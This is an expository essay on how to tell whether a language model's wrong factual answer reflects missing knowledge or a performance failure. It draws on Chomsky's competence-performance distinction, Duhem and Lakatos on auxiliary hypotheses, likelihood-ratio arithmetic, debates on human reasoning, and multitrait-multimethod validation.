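# When a wrong answer can be blamed on performance: evidence for knowledge that a language model fails to show

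## What it means to say a model knows what it got wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may lack the fact. But the same model sometimes answers correctly when the question is reworded, so it may have known the fact and failed to produce it. It may also have learned something false and repeated it in its answer. These last two explanations could be used to excuse any failure, because both concern a state inside the model that a single answer does not reveal.

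*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that names the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, and when asked where Oasis played their first gig, the same model correctly answers the Boardwalk. The example is an illustration rather than a reported test result, but it follows a documented pattern called the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one order fails on it in the other.

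There are at least four ways to explain the wrong answer, and they lead us to expect different things when the questioning goes on.

The model may be guessing, which means its answer rests on no specific stored content about the fact. Because the question mentions a famous band, a model with no information about the Boardwalk can still favour names that are common in writing about famous bands, so its guesses need not be random. If the model is guessing, asking the question repeatedly should produce several names, or one name that would suit almost any similar question. The answer should also vary with small changes in wording. Given four bands to choose from, the model should pick Oasis about one time in four, provided nothing else makes Oasis stand out. It should also do badly when asked where Oasis first played. In the example it does well on that question, which is strong evidence against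 its having no information about the fact, since a guess would be very unlikely to name that particular club.

Suppose instead that the model has absorbed from its training text that the Smiths played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Its answer "the Smiths" then accurately reproduces a stored falsehood. The model should give the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded. The falsehood should also affect related answers, so that the model names the Boardwalk when asked where the Smiths first played. Prompts that aid recall should not help, because the model has no correct answer to recall.

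In a retrieval failure, the model holds the correct content but its answer does not express it. Whether the model answers correctly should then depend on how it is asked. Reversing the question, listing some options or supplying the opening of an article about the band should each sometimes bring out the right answer, and should do so more often than the same help does with facts the model never learned. The comparison is needed because almost any model will give the right answer if the hint is generous enough.

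In suppression, unlike retrieval failure, the model can access the correct content, but training or context pushes it to say something else. A user may have insisted beforehand that the band was the Smiths, or a developer may have trained the model to decline questions about musicians. Without that pressure, the model should give the right answer unaided. The bare question about the Boardwalk contains no visible pressure, so anyone who proposes suppression in that case has to explain where the pressure comes from.

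These expectations overlap. A popular guess can recur as reliably as a stored falsehood, and a model can hold both a correct and an incorrect version of the same fact. A sceptic might also say that the model holds the Oasis fact in only one direction, so it really does lack the knowledge to answer the reverse question. Still, it is worth trying to tell the cases apart, because they need different repairs. Calderon and colleagues, who divide errors into missing knowledge and inaccessible knowledge, argue that missing knowledge calls for larger models or better coverage in the training data, while inaccessible knowledge calls for work after the initial stage of training. Neither repair is aimed at a falsehood that the model has learned well.

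### How a model arrives at an answer

Most current language models learn by predicting the next word in a sequence, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*. In practice, they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

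Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice favours the leading candidates. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

In a made-up case, each band name is one token and the model, at temperature 1, gives the Smiths a probability of 50%, Oasis 30% and a third band 20%. The probability of Oasis falls to about 24% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 32% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model names the Smiths every time. So when a model always gives the same wrong answer at a very low temperature, we can infer only that this answer is the most probable, not how close the others are.

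The result also depends on the number of samples and the pass mark. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses to each question at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. If the model gives the right answer, Oasis, 30% of the time, eight independent samples would include at least one right answer about 94% of the time, but five or more only about 6% of the time. The same model would therefore probably pass a test of whether it can *ever* say Oasis but fail a test of whether it *usually* does.

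Producing an answer also differs from recognising one. An open question requires the model to generate "Oasis" itself, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to select the name from a list. Selecting is easier for two reasons. The model will sometimes choose correctly by chance, and seeing "Oasis" in the list lets it go from the band to the club, which is the direction it can already manage. Recognition is therefore good evidence that the model has some relevant content, but weaker evidence that the content works in both directions.

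A model computes its probabilities using weights and activations, which are both sets of numbers. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The network computes new activations, layer by layer, for each text it is given, and those in the last layer determine the token scores. Researchers with access to the model can record the activations in earlier layers and look there for signs of the correct answer when the output is wrong. They often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from the activations.

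### What "stored" means

A stored belief is a lasting state of a model, with a definite content, that shapes the model's answers across many contexts. The term does not imply that the model is conscious or that it holds the content the way a person holds a conviction.

Even this thin sense has requirements. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state *R* of a system to represent some feature *z*. First, *R* must carry mutual information about *z*, defined as *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of a variable's average uncertainty. Mutual information is above zero when knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Second, the system must be able to use that information. Third, using it must enable robust behaviour towards *z*, meaning behaviour that survives small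 changes in the surroundings. Fourth, *R* must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs. A stored belief, as defined above, must also last, so it is located in the weights rather than in an activation pattern, which the weights produce on one occasion.

The information condition is very easy to meet on its own. Almost everything in a network correlates with something, and a state can correlate with the right answer without helping to produce it. The robustness condition implies that a regular error does not prove that the stored content is false, because the model may be applying a faulty procedure to correct content. Yetman imagines someone who navigates Toronto with a good map but lines up its compass rose backwards, and so gets lost in a regular way.

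### Competence and performance

The idea that a failure may reveal little about an underlying ability is much older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Speech contains false starts, slips and changes of plan, and the linguist has to infer from it the rules the speaker has mastered.

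One of Chomsky's examples contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". English grammar permits it, but hardly anyone can follow it at first hearing. Chomsky attributes this to limited memory. This is more than an excuse, because a limit on memory predicts which long sentences will give trouble. A listener with a bounded memory can in principle cope with clauses that pile up at the end of a sentence, as in "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", but must fail once clauses are nested inside one another deeply enough. Chomsky acknowledges a gap in this account. He suspects that nesting a clause inside another of the same type is harder still. If so, limited memory does not explain the extra difficulty, and he has to assume that listeners also have trouble starting a procedure while they are already running it.

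Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, and the shape of their vocal tract might have been the whole reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks that when a failure persists after the obvious obstacle is removed, we can be more confident that the competence is missing.

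Firestone finds a machine counterpart in work by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks on simple visual relations. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find that task trivial and had the same two labels to choose from, so Firestone reads the failure as a real difference in ability. His conclusion applies to the networks of the time, but the reasoning is general. Distinguishing competence from performance can support the conclusion that a system lacks an ability, as well as the conclusion that it has one.

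Both of these accounts describe competence as knowledge, a word some might reserve for people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without using that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success for a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Philosophers and linguists still dispute how much of Chomsky's distinction applies to language models, but we can at least apply this version to a model without first deciding whether it has a mind.

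"Ideal conditions" are difficult to define. If any conditions under which the model succeeds count as ideal, no failure can be evidence that it lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf propose checking what caused the failure. If the fault lies in the same parts and operations that explain the system's successes, the competence itself is in question. Otherwise, the cause is an auxiliary factor, something that impairs performance without being part of the competence under test.

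Before applying the check, we have to say which competence we are testing, and for facts that is partly a choice. Calderon and colleagues say that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that restore the original surrounding text, and *knows* the fact only if it answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. A model that fails the Boardwalk question therefore does not know the Oasis fact in their sense, however well it does when asked about Oasis. Someone who uses "know" more loosely will say that it does, but may agree with them entirely about what the model can do.

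### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. The most familiar is a demand the task makes beyond the ability being tested. They cite Hu and Frank, who compared two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar. The first shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks for the number of the better sentence. The second checks which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Comparing probabilities often makes the model look more capable. Answering a question about grammar takes a further skill, which a model can lack even if it tracks grammar perfectly well.

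A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. One test sentence describes someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favours "jars" as the answer after a few passes but switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

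Mechanisms inside a network can also interfere with one another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised its training examples and later formed a general procedure for the sums. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed them. Until then, its test score understated what one part of the network could already compute.

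In all three cases there is evidence besides the failure itself, whether a second measure, a change in the amount of computation, or a mechanism that researchers have found inside the network. Without such evidence, explaining a wrong answer by hidden knowledge is ad hoc.

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that success and failure are both defeasible evidence, meaning that later findings can overturn it. A model may name Oasis only because the band came up earlier in the conversation, or miss it because of the order of the question. They complain that researchers explain away a model's successes more readily than its failures. The complaint seems fair, but correcting the imbalance means holding both kinds of explanation to the same standard, so someone who says that the model knew about Oasis has to show what kept it from giving that answer.

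## When an explanation of a failed answer can itself be tested

Suppose someone claims that the model has stored the fact about Oasis but the order of the question kept it from giving the right answer. The wrong answer alone cannot refute this claim. The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the general reason in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), which is that a hypothesis yields no prediction by itself. A physicist who tests one also has to assume that the instruments work and that the rest of the physics behind the experiment is right. If a hypothesis *H* and auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, … *Aₙ* together imply a result that does not appear, then at least one of them is false, but not necessarily *H*.

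The same holds for a question put to a model. "The model has stored the fact" implies "the model will answer Oasis" only if the model can use the fact in the direction the question requires, its training does not lead it to decline to answer, and sampling does not happen to pick a less probable name.

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, a guide for social scientists who use language models, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) list four possible causes of a failed task. The task may be beyond every language model, or only beyond the one in use. The model may be capable of the task, but its alignment (the later training that makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful output) gets in the way. Or the researcher may have written a poor prompt. Argyle and colleagues warn against blaming language models in general for failures caused by a poor prompt, and against endlessly rewriting prompts when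 the model was never fit for the task.

They add that one success is enough to show a potential capacity, but one failure does not show that it is missing. The claim about success seems right for a long piece of work that nobody could produce by luck. It is less convincing for a short factual answer, which a model can get right by chance.

Researchers can disagree about the cause of even a famous failure. In 2024, well-known models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". Argyle and colleagues cite this as an example of a task beyond the capacity of language models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, attribute it to the way models receive text. The word may arrive as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

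Both explanations fit the wrong count, but they imply different results in other tests. If the tokens cause the error, the model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between its letters, making each letter a separate token. It should also miscount letters in other words whose tokens contain several letters. If no language model can do the task, the spacing should make no difference, and a single model that reliably counts letters would refute this explanation.

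Grzankowski and colleagues think we can still credit a model with an ability after it fails, as long as another explanation accounts for the failure better than the absence of that ability does. But it is hard to say what makes an explanation better.

### What an added assumption has to do

Astronomy has two well-known cases. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also didn't match the theory, and Le Verrier later proposed that another unseen planet, Vulcan, lay close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

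Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory as a whole easier to test. Neptune and Vulcan both qualified, because astronomers could calculate where to look for them. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, argued in 1970 that an added assumption should predict new facts and that at least some of those predictions should turn out to be true. Neptune met both demands, but Vulcan met only the first.

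An ad hoc rescue protects a claim from a failed test with an explanation that has no independent support or testable consequences. Saying that the model "got confused" by the Boardwalk question is an ad hoc rescue, because no further observation bears on it. Blaming the order of the question, however, can be tested. If the order caused the failure, the model should also answer questions about other bands and clubs in one order but not the other, and it should fail in both orders for gigs it never read about.

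Argyle and colleagues apply Lakatos's rule to research on language models. They argue that a report of what a model can or cannot do is only a fact until the researcher says why it holds and under what conditions. That may be a little too dismissive of plain reports, which other people can use, but it is a fair demand on anyone who wants to find the cause of a wrong answer.

### The argument in numbers

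The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, we multiply the odds before the test by this ratio:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose we give the model a cue, such as the first few letters of the answer. We'll use made-up probabilities to illustrate. The cue brings out the right answer with probability 0.7 if the model has stored the fact, and 0.1 if it has not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a success and 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for a failure. After a success, someone who started at even odds should be 87.5% confident that the model has stored the fact. After a failure, they should be 25% confident.

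If the defender of the claim excuses every failure of the cue by saying that something must have got in the way, then failure is as likely with the fact stored as without it. Its probability is 0.9 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and a failure no longer counts against the claim.

Someone who claims that a model knows a fact can't excuse its failures and still count its successes as evidence, because the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 1. If a model that has stored the fact fails 90% of the time with the cue, it succeeds only 10% of the time, as often as a model without the fact. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for both success and failure, so the result with the cue is no evidence of whether the model has stored the fact. Doing both amounts to using a probability of 0.9 for failure and 0.7 for success, which add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

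A more definite excuse weakens the evidence less. Suppose that an obstacle affects half of the trials, and that a model that has stored the fact succeeds in only 10% of those. If we can't tell which trials are affected, the model's overall chance of success is 40%. The ratio for success then falls from 7 to 4, and the ratio for failure rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If we can tell, we set the affected trials aside as uninformative, and the original ratios apply to the rest.

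Being able to detect the obstacle matters even more after repeated failures. Five independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, have a combined ratio of 1/243, which should lower someone's confidence that the model has the knowledge from 90% to about 4%. But if there is an even chance that a single undetected obstacle affected all five trials, the combined ratio is about 1/2, and confidence should fall only to about 82%. More failures of the same kind would hardly change that. Someone can therefore use one vague excuse to explain away any number of failures, unless somebody checks whether the obstacle was there.

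A defender can also keep trying prompts until one works. If a model lacks the fact but has a 0.1 chance of answering correctly on each of twenty independent prompts, it will be right at least once 88% of the time. If we are told only that at least one of the twenty prompts worked, the likelihood ratio in favor of knowledge is only about 1.1. Argyle and colleagues ask researchers to publish their failed attempts, along with the model, the date, the settings and the full prompts. They mainly want to save other teams from repeating the work, but we also need this record to judge how strongly a reported success supports the claim that the model knows the fact.

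### Cohen and the psychologists

Psychologists had a very similar argument about people. It arose partly from a problem that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked to turn over the cards needed to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but few people choose it. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others found many more problems that people regularly get wrong, most of them about probability.

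The interpretation that *Reason and Rationality* calls pessimistic is that ordinary people lack the competence to handle many such tasks and fall back on simple rules of thumb. The philosopher L. J. Cohen rejected this in 1981. He argued that our standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions about particular arguments, which logicians organize. A theory of people's competence has to predict those same intuitions, so he concluded that the theory must agree with the standards and that people's underlying competence is rational.

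Cohen therefore had to explain the experiments some other way. He thought that some had found genuine illusions, which he treated as errors of performance, and that others had shown only that the subjects did not know enough mathematics or science. In the rest, he thought the psychologists were at fault, because they had applied the right standard badly or chosen the wrong one.

Critics complained that no experiment could count against a defence of this kind. Kahneman compared it to a lawyer's kit of excuses for the accused, such as "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". The psychologist Lance Rips remarked that a determined sceptic can explain away almost any apparent mistake in logic. Cohen could have answered that his argument was philosophical and that he never meant experiments to decide it. In that case, experiments could not support it either,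 because an all-purpose excuse makes both of our likelihood ratios equal to 1.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) looked for a way to test each of these explanations. They defined a performance error as a passing lapse of attention or memory in someone who has the competence. If all mistakes are such lapses, and lapses occur at random, then people who make a mistake on one task should be no more likely than others to make one on a different task, so scores on the two tasks should not correlate.

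The tasks included Wason's cards and syllogisms such as "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk", which is valid although the conclusion is false. In another task, students had to choose between the results of a large survey of car buyers and the heartfelt advice of one friend. Across two studies of university students, Stanovich and West found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 between tasks, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Hitchcock (2000) summarises a test with four types of task and reports that every pair correlated except statistical reasoning and evaluating arguments.

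Stanovich and West concluded that lapses account for only a small part of people's mistakes. The correlations rule out the view that lapses account for all mistakes. They are weaker evidence about what share of mistakes lapses explain, because a correlation of 0.3 means that scores on one task account for only about 9% of the variation in scores on the other. But short tests are noisy, and Stanovich and West report considerably higher correlations after correcting for this.

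They tested separately whether lasting limits on mental capacity explain errors. If people go wrong because a problem overtaxes them, those with less general ability should go wrong more often. Total scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlated with performance on all eight tasks in the expected direction. The correlation was 0.47 for syllogisms in one study but only about 0.17 for outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Overconfidence was almost unrelated to ability, so limited capacity does little to explain it. Later summaries, including Burgoyne and colleagues' *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), also report positive correlations between measures of the two. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts most of the correlations for probabilistic and scientific reasoning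 between 0.20 and 0.35.

The most damaging reply was that lapses need not be random. Ulrich Hoffrage pointed out that an attentive person will tend to do well on every task and a tired one badly on every task, so lapses can correlate too. Earl Hunt added that people of lower intelligence may lapse more often. If they are right, researchers cannot tell from the correlations how many of the mistakes were lapses. Hoffrage still reached much the same conclusion as Stanovich and West, rather than siding with Cohen, and his grounds look better than theirs. He thought researchers should look at how people arrive at their answers. In studies of probability problems, he and Gerd Gigerenzer had read participants' written workings and had rarely found a correct method spoiled by a careless slip.

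Monica Bucciarelli thought they had underestimated lapses. She described an experiment in which people worked through the same syllogisms twice, once with shapes that stood for the terms and once without. Only 60% of their conclusions were logically the same both times. Some of the difference may have come from the shapes, but the result suggests that people's reasoning varies a good deal from one occasion to the next.

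Ralph Hertwig defended another of the excuses, that people had understood the question differently from the experimenter. Tversky and Kahneman had described a woman called Linda and asked students to rank several statements about her by probability. Only 11% ranked "is a bank teller" above "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", although everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Yet Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had found that 82% of eight-year-olds could say whether a set of pictures showed more flowers or more primulas, which depends on the same principle. Hertwig blamed the word "probability", which in everyday speech can also mean something like believability. His explanation could have failed a test, because if it is right, the mistake should become rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead. He cites experiments in which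 this rewording can make the mistake disappear.

Stanovich and West gave an example of how the same sort of excuse can become empty. Bill prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a trader could make money from him indefinitely by charging a little for each swap. A defender can still make Bill's preferences consistent by saying that the last A was really a different object, "A offered straight after a choice between two other things". But the same relabelling would work for any circular preferences, so we learn nothing about Bill from it, and a trader could still take his money.

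### Four conditions for excusing a failure

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a momentary lapse is an unlucky sample, which we can check for by asking again. People who claim that a model has hidden knowledge usually blame something more lasting, such as the wording of the question or the model's training. If they are right, failures should be concentrated where that obstacle is present. But Hoffrage's reply to Stanovich and West shows that it is not enough to find that failures are correlated, because we also need to know what they have in common.

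Anyone who blames a wrong answer on performance should name the interfering factor in advance, measure it separately from the failures, use it to predict where the model will fail and where it will not, and state a result that would show the claim is wrong.

Naming the suspected factor in advance guards against coincidence, because a set of questions can be divided after the fact in many ways, such as by length, topic or word order. If we try twenty irrelevant factors, and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing linked to the failures, the chance that at least one will appear linked is 64%. Someone who notices a pattern afterwards can still propose it as an explanation, but should then test it on new questions.

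If the only evidence that a factor interfered is the wrong answer it is meant to explain, the explanation is circular. Some factors are easy to measure separately. For example, we can run the tokenizer to see how it divides the word "strawberry", without asking the model to count anything. Alignment is harder to measure separately because we usually see its effects only in what the model says. One option is to measure how often the model declines harmless questions on the same subject when nobody doubts that it knows the answers.

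The prediction has to cover successes as well as failures. Argyle and colleagues cite studies in which models refused or failed a task because the prompt contained a racial stereotype, even one that had nothing to do with the task. To test whether this explains why a model got a set of facts wrong, someone could write each question in two versions that differ only in whether they include the stereotype. If the explanation is right, the model should do well without the stereotype and badly with it. The test also needs facts that the model never learned, and the model should do badly on these in both versions. If it improves just as much on these facts when the stereotype is removed, the change has probably made the answers easier to guess, and the improvement is no evidence that the model knew the facts it originally got wrong.

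In that experiment, the defender could say beforehand that the claim fails if, once the stereotype is removed, the model does no better on the disputed facts than on facts it never learned. One trial will seldom be enough, so the defender should also say how many questions they will ask and how large a difference they expect.

An excuse that doesn't meet these conditions may still be true. If the defence of the Oasis claim is ad hoc, we have less reason to believe the claim, but the model may still know the fact.

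### Dismissing a success

Sceptics can rescue their position in the same way. They can say of any correct answer that the model has only memorised its training text. Gilestro describes the general pattern in *The Mimicry Trap*. People already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing cannot have an ability reclassify its behaviour as imitation, even when the same behaviour would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else.

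New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food and use one tool to fetch another. As these demonstrations accumulated, doubters attributed them to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to an adaptation for one special kind of problem. Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insect cognition, treats this as moving the goalposts. But changing an explanation can be a proper response to evidence, as when a doubter gives up "instinct" after watching a crow solve an unfamiliar problem. The replacement explanation should be judged by whether it led to any predictions and whether they came true.

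He asks sceptics to state what would change their minds, and he sets three requirements for the answer. It must describe a test that someone could run, the test must also count in favour of a person or an animal that passed it, and the sceptic must commit to it before the results come in. These requirements are close to the conditions for excusing a failure, and a defender of hidden knowledge should accept them too, by saying what would show that the model does *not* know.

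Memorisation can be a good explanation when someone tests it. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other instructors set. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. If so, the tutor can check which questions were reused, and the student should have done well on those and poorly on the others. If the student also does well on new questions, this explanation is wrong.

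The objection that a model "only memorised" an answer needs more care when the answer is a fact. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone where Oasis played their first gig. A person has to read it or hear it somewhere, and we don't usually say that this stops them from knowing it. Gilestro similarly complains about critics who hold training data against a model but don't hold education against a person. The objection is serious if it means that the model can complete one familiar sentence but can't use the information in any other way. In that case, the model should fail when we reword the question.

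Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers a reworded question correctly with probability 0.8 if it can use the fact freely, and 0.2 if it has only memorised a sentence. A failure then favours memorisation by 4 to 1, and a success counts against it by the same factor. But if a sceptic explains every success by assuming, without checking, that the new wording was also in the training text, the probability of success becomes 0.8 on either view, and the probability of failure 0.2. Failures are then no longer evidence that the model has only memorised a sentence.

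Gilestro accepts that a particular objection about memorised test material can be sound. He also argues that those who deny language models any intelligence must now make their case, though he calls this the most contested part of his argument. Even if he is right, this does little to show whether a model knows a particular fact. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, according to figures Gilestro cites, but a model could do that without having learned which band first played at the Boardwalk.

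## Whether different measures of knowledge agree

If a model fails to name Oasis but someone thinks it knows the fact, we can measure its knowledge in another way and see whether the results agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the measures would probably disagree for a model that didn't know the fact. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out how to check this for psychological tests.

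A test score depends partly on the trait the tester wants to measure and partly on the method. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings of different traits probably agreed because they shared a method. Perhaps the children gave classmates they liked good marks for everything.

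Measures have convergent validity when different methods of measuring the same thing agree. They have discriminant validity when measures of different things do not agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske wanted both. In particular, they wanted measurements of the same trait by different methods to agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method.

### Two facts and three methods

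The same check works for facts. In the made-up table below, a hundred models are tested on two facts: that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and that Grant Richards published the first edition of James Joyce's *Dubliners*. For each fact, we record how often a model answers an open question correctly, how much probability it gives to "true" when shown the correct statement, and how often it picks the right answer from a list. Each number in the table is the correlation between two of these results across the models.

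| | Oasis, open | Oasis, true/false | Oasis, list | Joyce, open | Joyce, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis, true/false | 0.50 | | | | |
| Oasis, list | 0.57 | 0.45 | | | |
| Joyce, open | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | |
| Joyce, true/false | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 | |
| Joyce, list | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The correlations of 0.15 between different facts measured by different methods are above zero because more capable models tend to know more facts in general. The open question and the list pass because they correlate at 0.57 when they measure the same fact, well above the correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 between the two facts when both are measured by the same method.

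The true/false results do worse. The two sets, one about a band and the other about a publisher, correlate at 0.55 with each other but at only 0.50 and 0.45 with the other measures of the same fact. Some models probably call statements true more often than others do, regardless of content. The true/false results still carry some information about the fact, since 0.45 is well above 0.15, but a high true/false score could easily mislead us. Campbell and Fiske also asked that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method we use, but we would need at least three facts to check this.

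Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined whether the method of testing affects real benchmark results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. "Reasoning" is a much vaguer target than a single fact, so some of these benchmarks may disagree because their makers meant different things by the word. Even so, the result suggests that two multiple-choice scores may not be independent evidence.

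We can't compute a correlation from a single model, but we can apply the same reasoning by changing parts of the fact. If a model accepts that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, it should not also accept that the Smiths did, or that Oasis first played at some other club. If it accepts all three statements, its judgement is not evidence that it knows where Oasis first played.

### Why five paraphrases count for little more than one

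Two measures of whether a model knows a fact should agree overall, because both respond to whether the model has stored it. We need them to be otherwise independent, meaning that success on one does not make success on the other more likely, either among models that have stored the fact or among models that have not.

Answers to paraphrases of one question are far from independent. Suppose one right answer has a likelihood ratio of 7, like a success with the cue in the earlier example. If the answers to five paraphrases were independent, five right answers would have a ratio of 7⁵, or 16,807. But a model that says "Oasis" because the band is famous will probably give that answer to all five. If the paraphrases always get the same answer, the ratio for all five is still 7.

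Most cases fall between these extremes. If we average the results of *n* paraphrases, and the errors of each pair correlate at *r*, the average is as precise as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to about 1.09 questions. Asking where Oasis first played would add more, because the fame of the band does not help a model to name the club. If a right answer to that question had a ratio of 4 and its errors were independent of the first question's, the two together would have a ratio of 28.

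Campbell and Fiske described the difference between reliability and validity as one of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measure gives steady results (reliability), while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures what we want (validity). Paraphrases of a question are similar methods, so they mostly test reliability, though they can still show that a model has only memorised a sentence.

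### Five ways to measure knowledge of a fact

The most direct measure is the probability that the model will produce the right answer. For an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *aₙ*, given a question *q*, we multiply the probabilities of the tokens:

*P*(*a*|*q*) = *P*(*a*₁|*q*) × *P*(*a*₂|*q*, *a*₁) × … × *P*(*aₙ*|*q*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁).

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long names. A three-token name whose tokens each have probability 0.5 gets only 0.125, so researchers sometimes take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, which brings it back to 0.5. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that models also give more frequent strings higher probability in more contexts, whether or not they are correct. A more lenient measure checks only whether the right answer is among the likeliest candidates. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* introduces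 one called Hits@k and reports that right answers often appear among the high-probability candidates when the model gives a wrong or "unsure" answer. This evidence gets weaker as more candidates are allowed, since a long list of likely British bands would include Oasis even if the model didn't know it was the answer.

We can also show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) first defines a model as consistent if it approves the answer it has just produced. A model that approves everything would be perfectly consistent by that definition, and the paper later replaces it. *RankAlign* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring how likely the model is to produce each of many candidate answers and how likely it is to approve each one, then correlating the two sets of scores.

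Some models approve everything they are asked to judge, but their underlying scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, but the model said yes to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%. When a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the margin of the model's score for "yes" over its score for "no" was larger for the valid one in about 89% of pairs. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised accuracy to 81% without changing the model. So when judging and producing seem to disagree, we should compare the underlying scores before drawing conclusions from the verdicts.

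A real disagreement between the two measures can also be a normal stage of learning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge the facts correctly before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to judge them. Davidson and colleagues also found the same order in current commercial models, including GPT 5.4, which they asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. A model that can judge a fact but not produce it may therefore have only half learned it and need more exposure to it in training.

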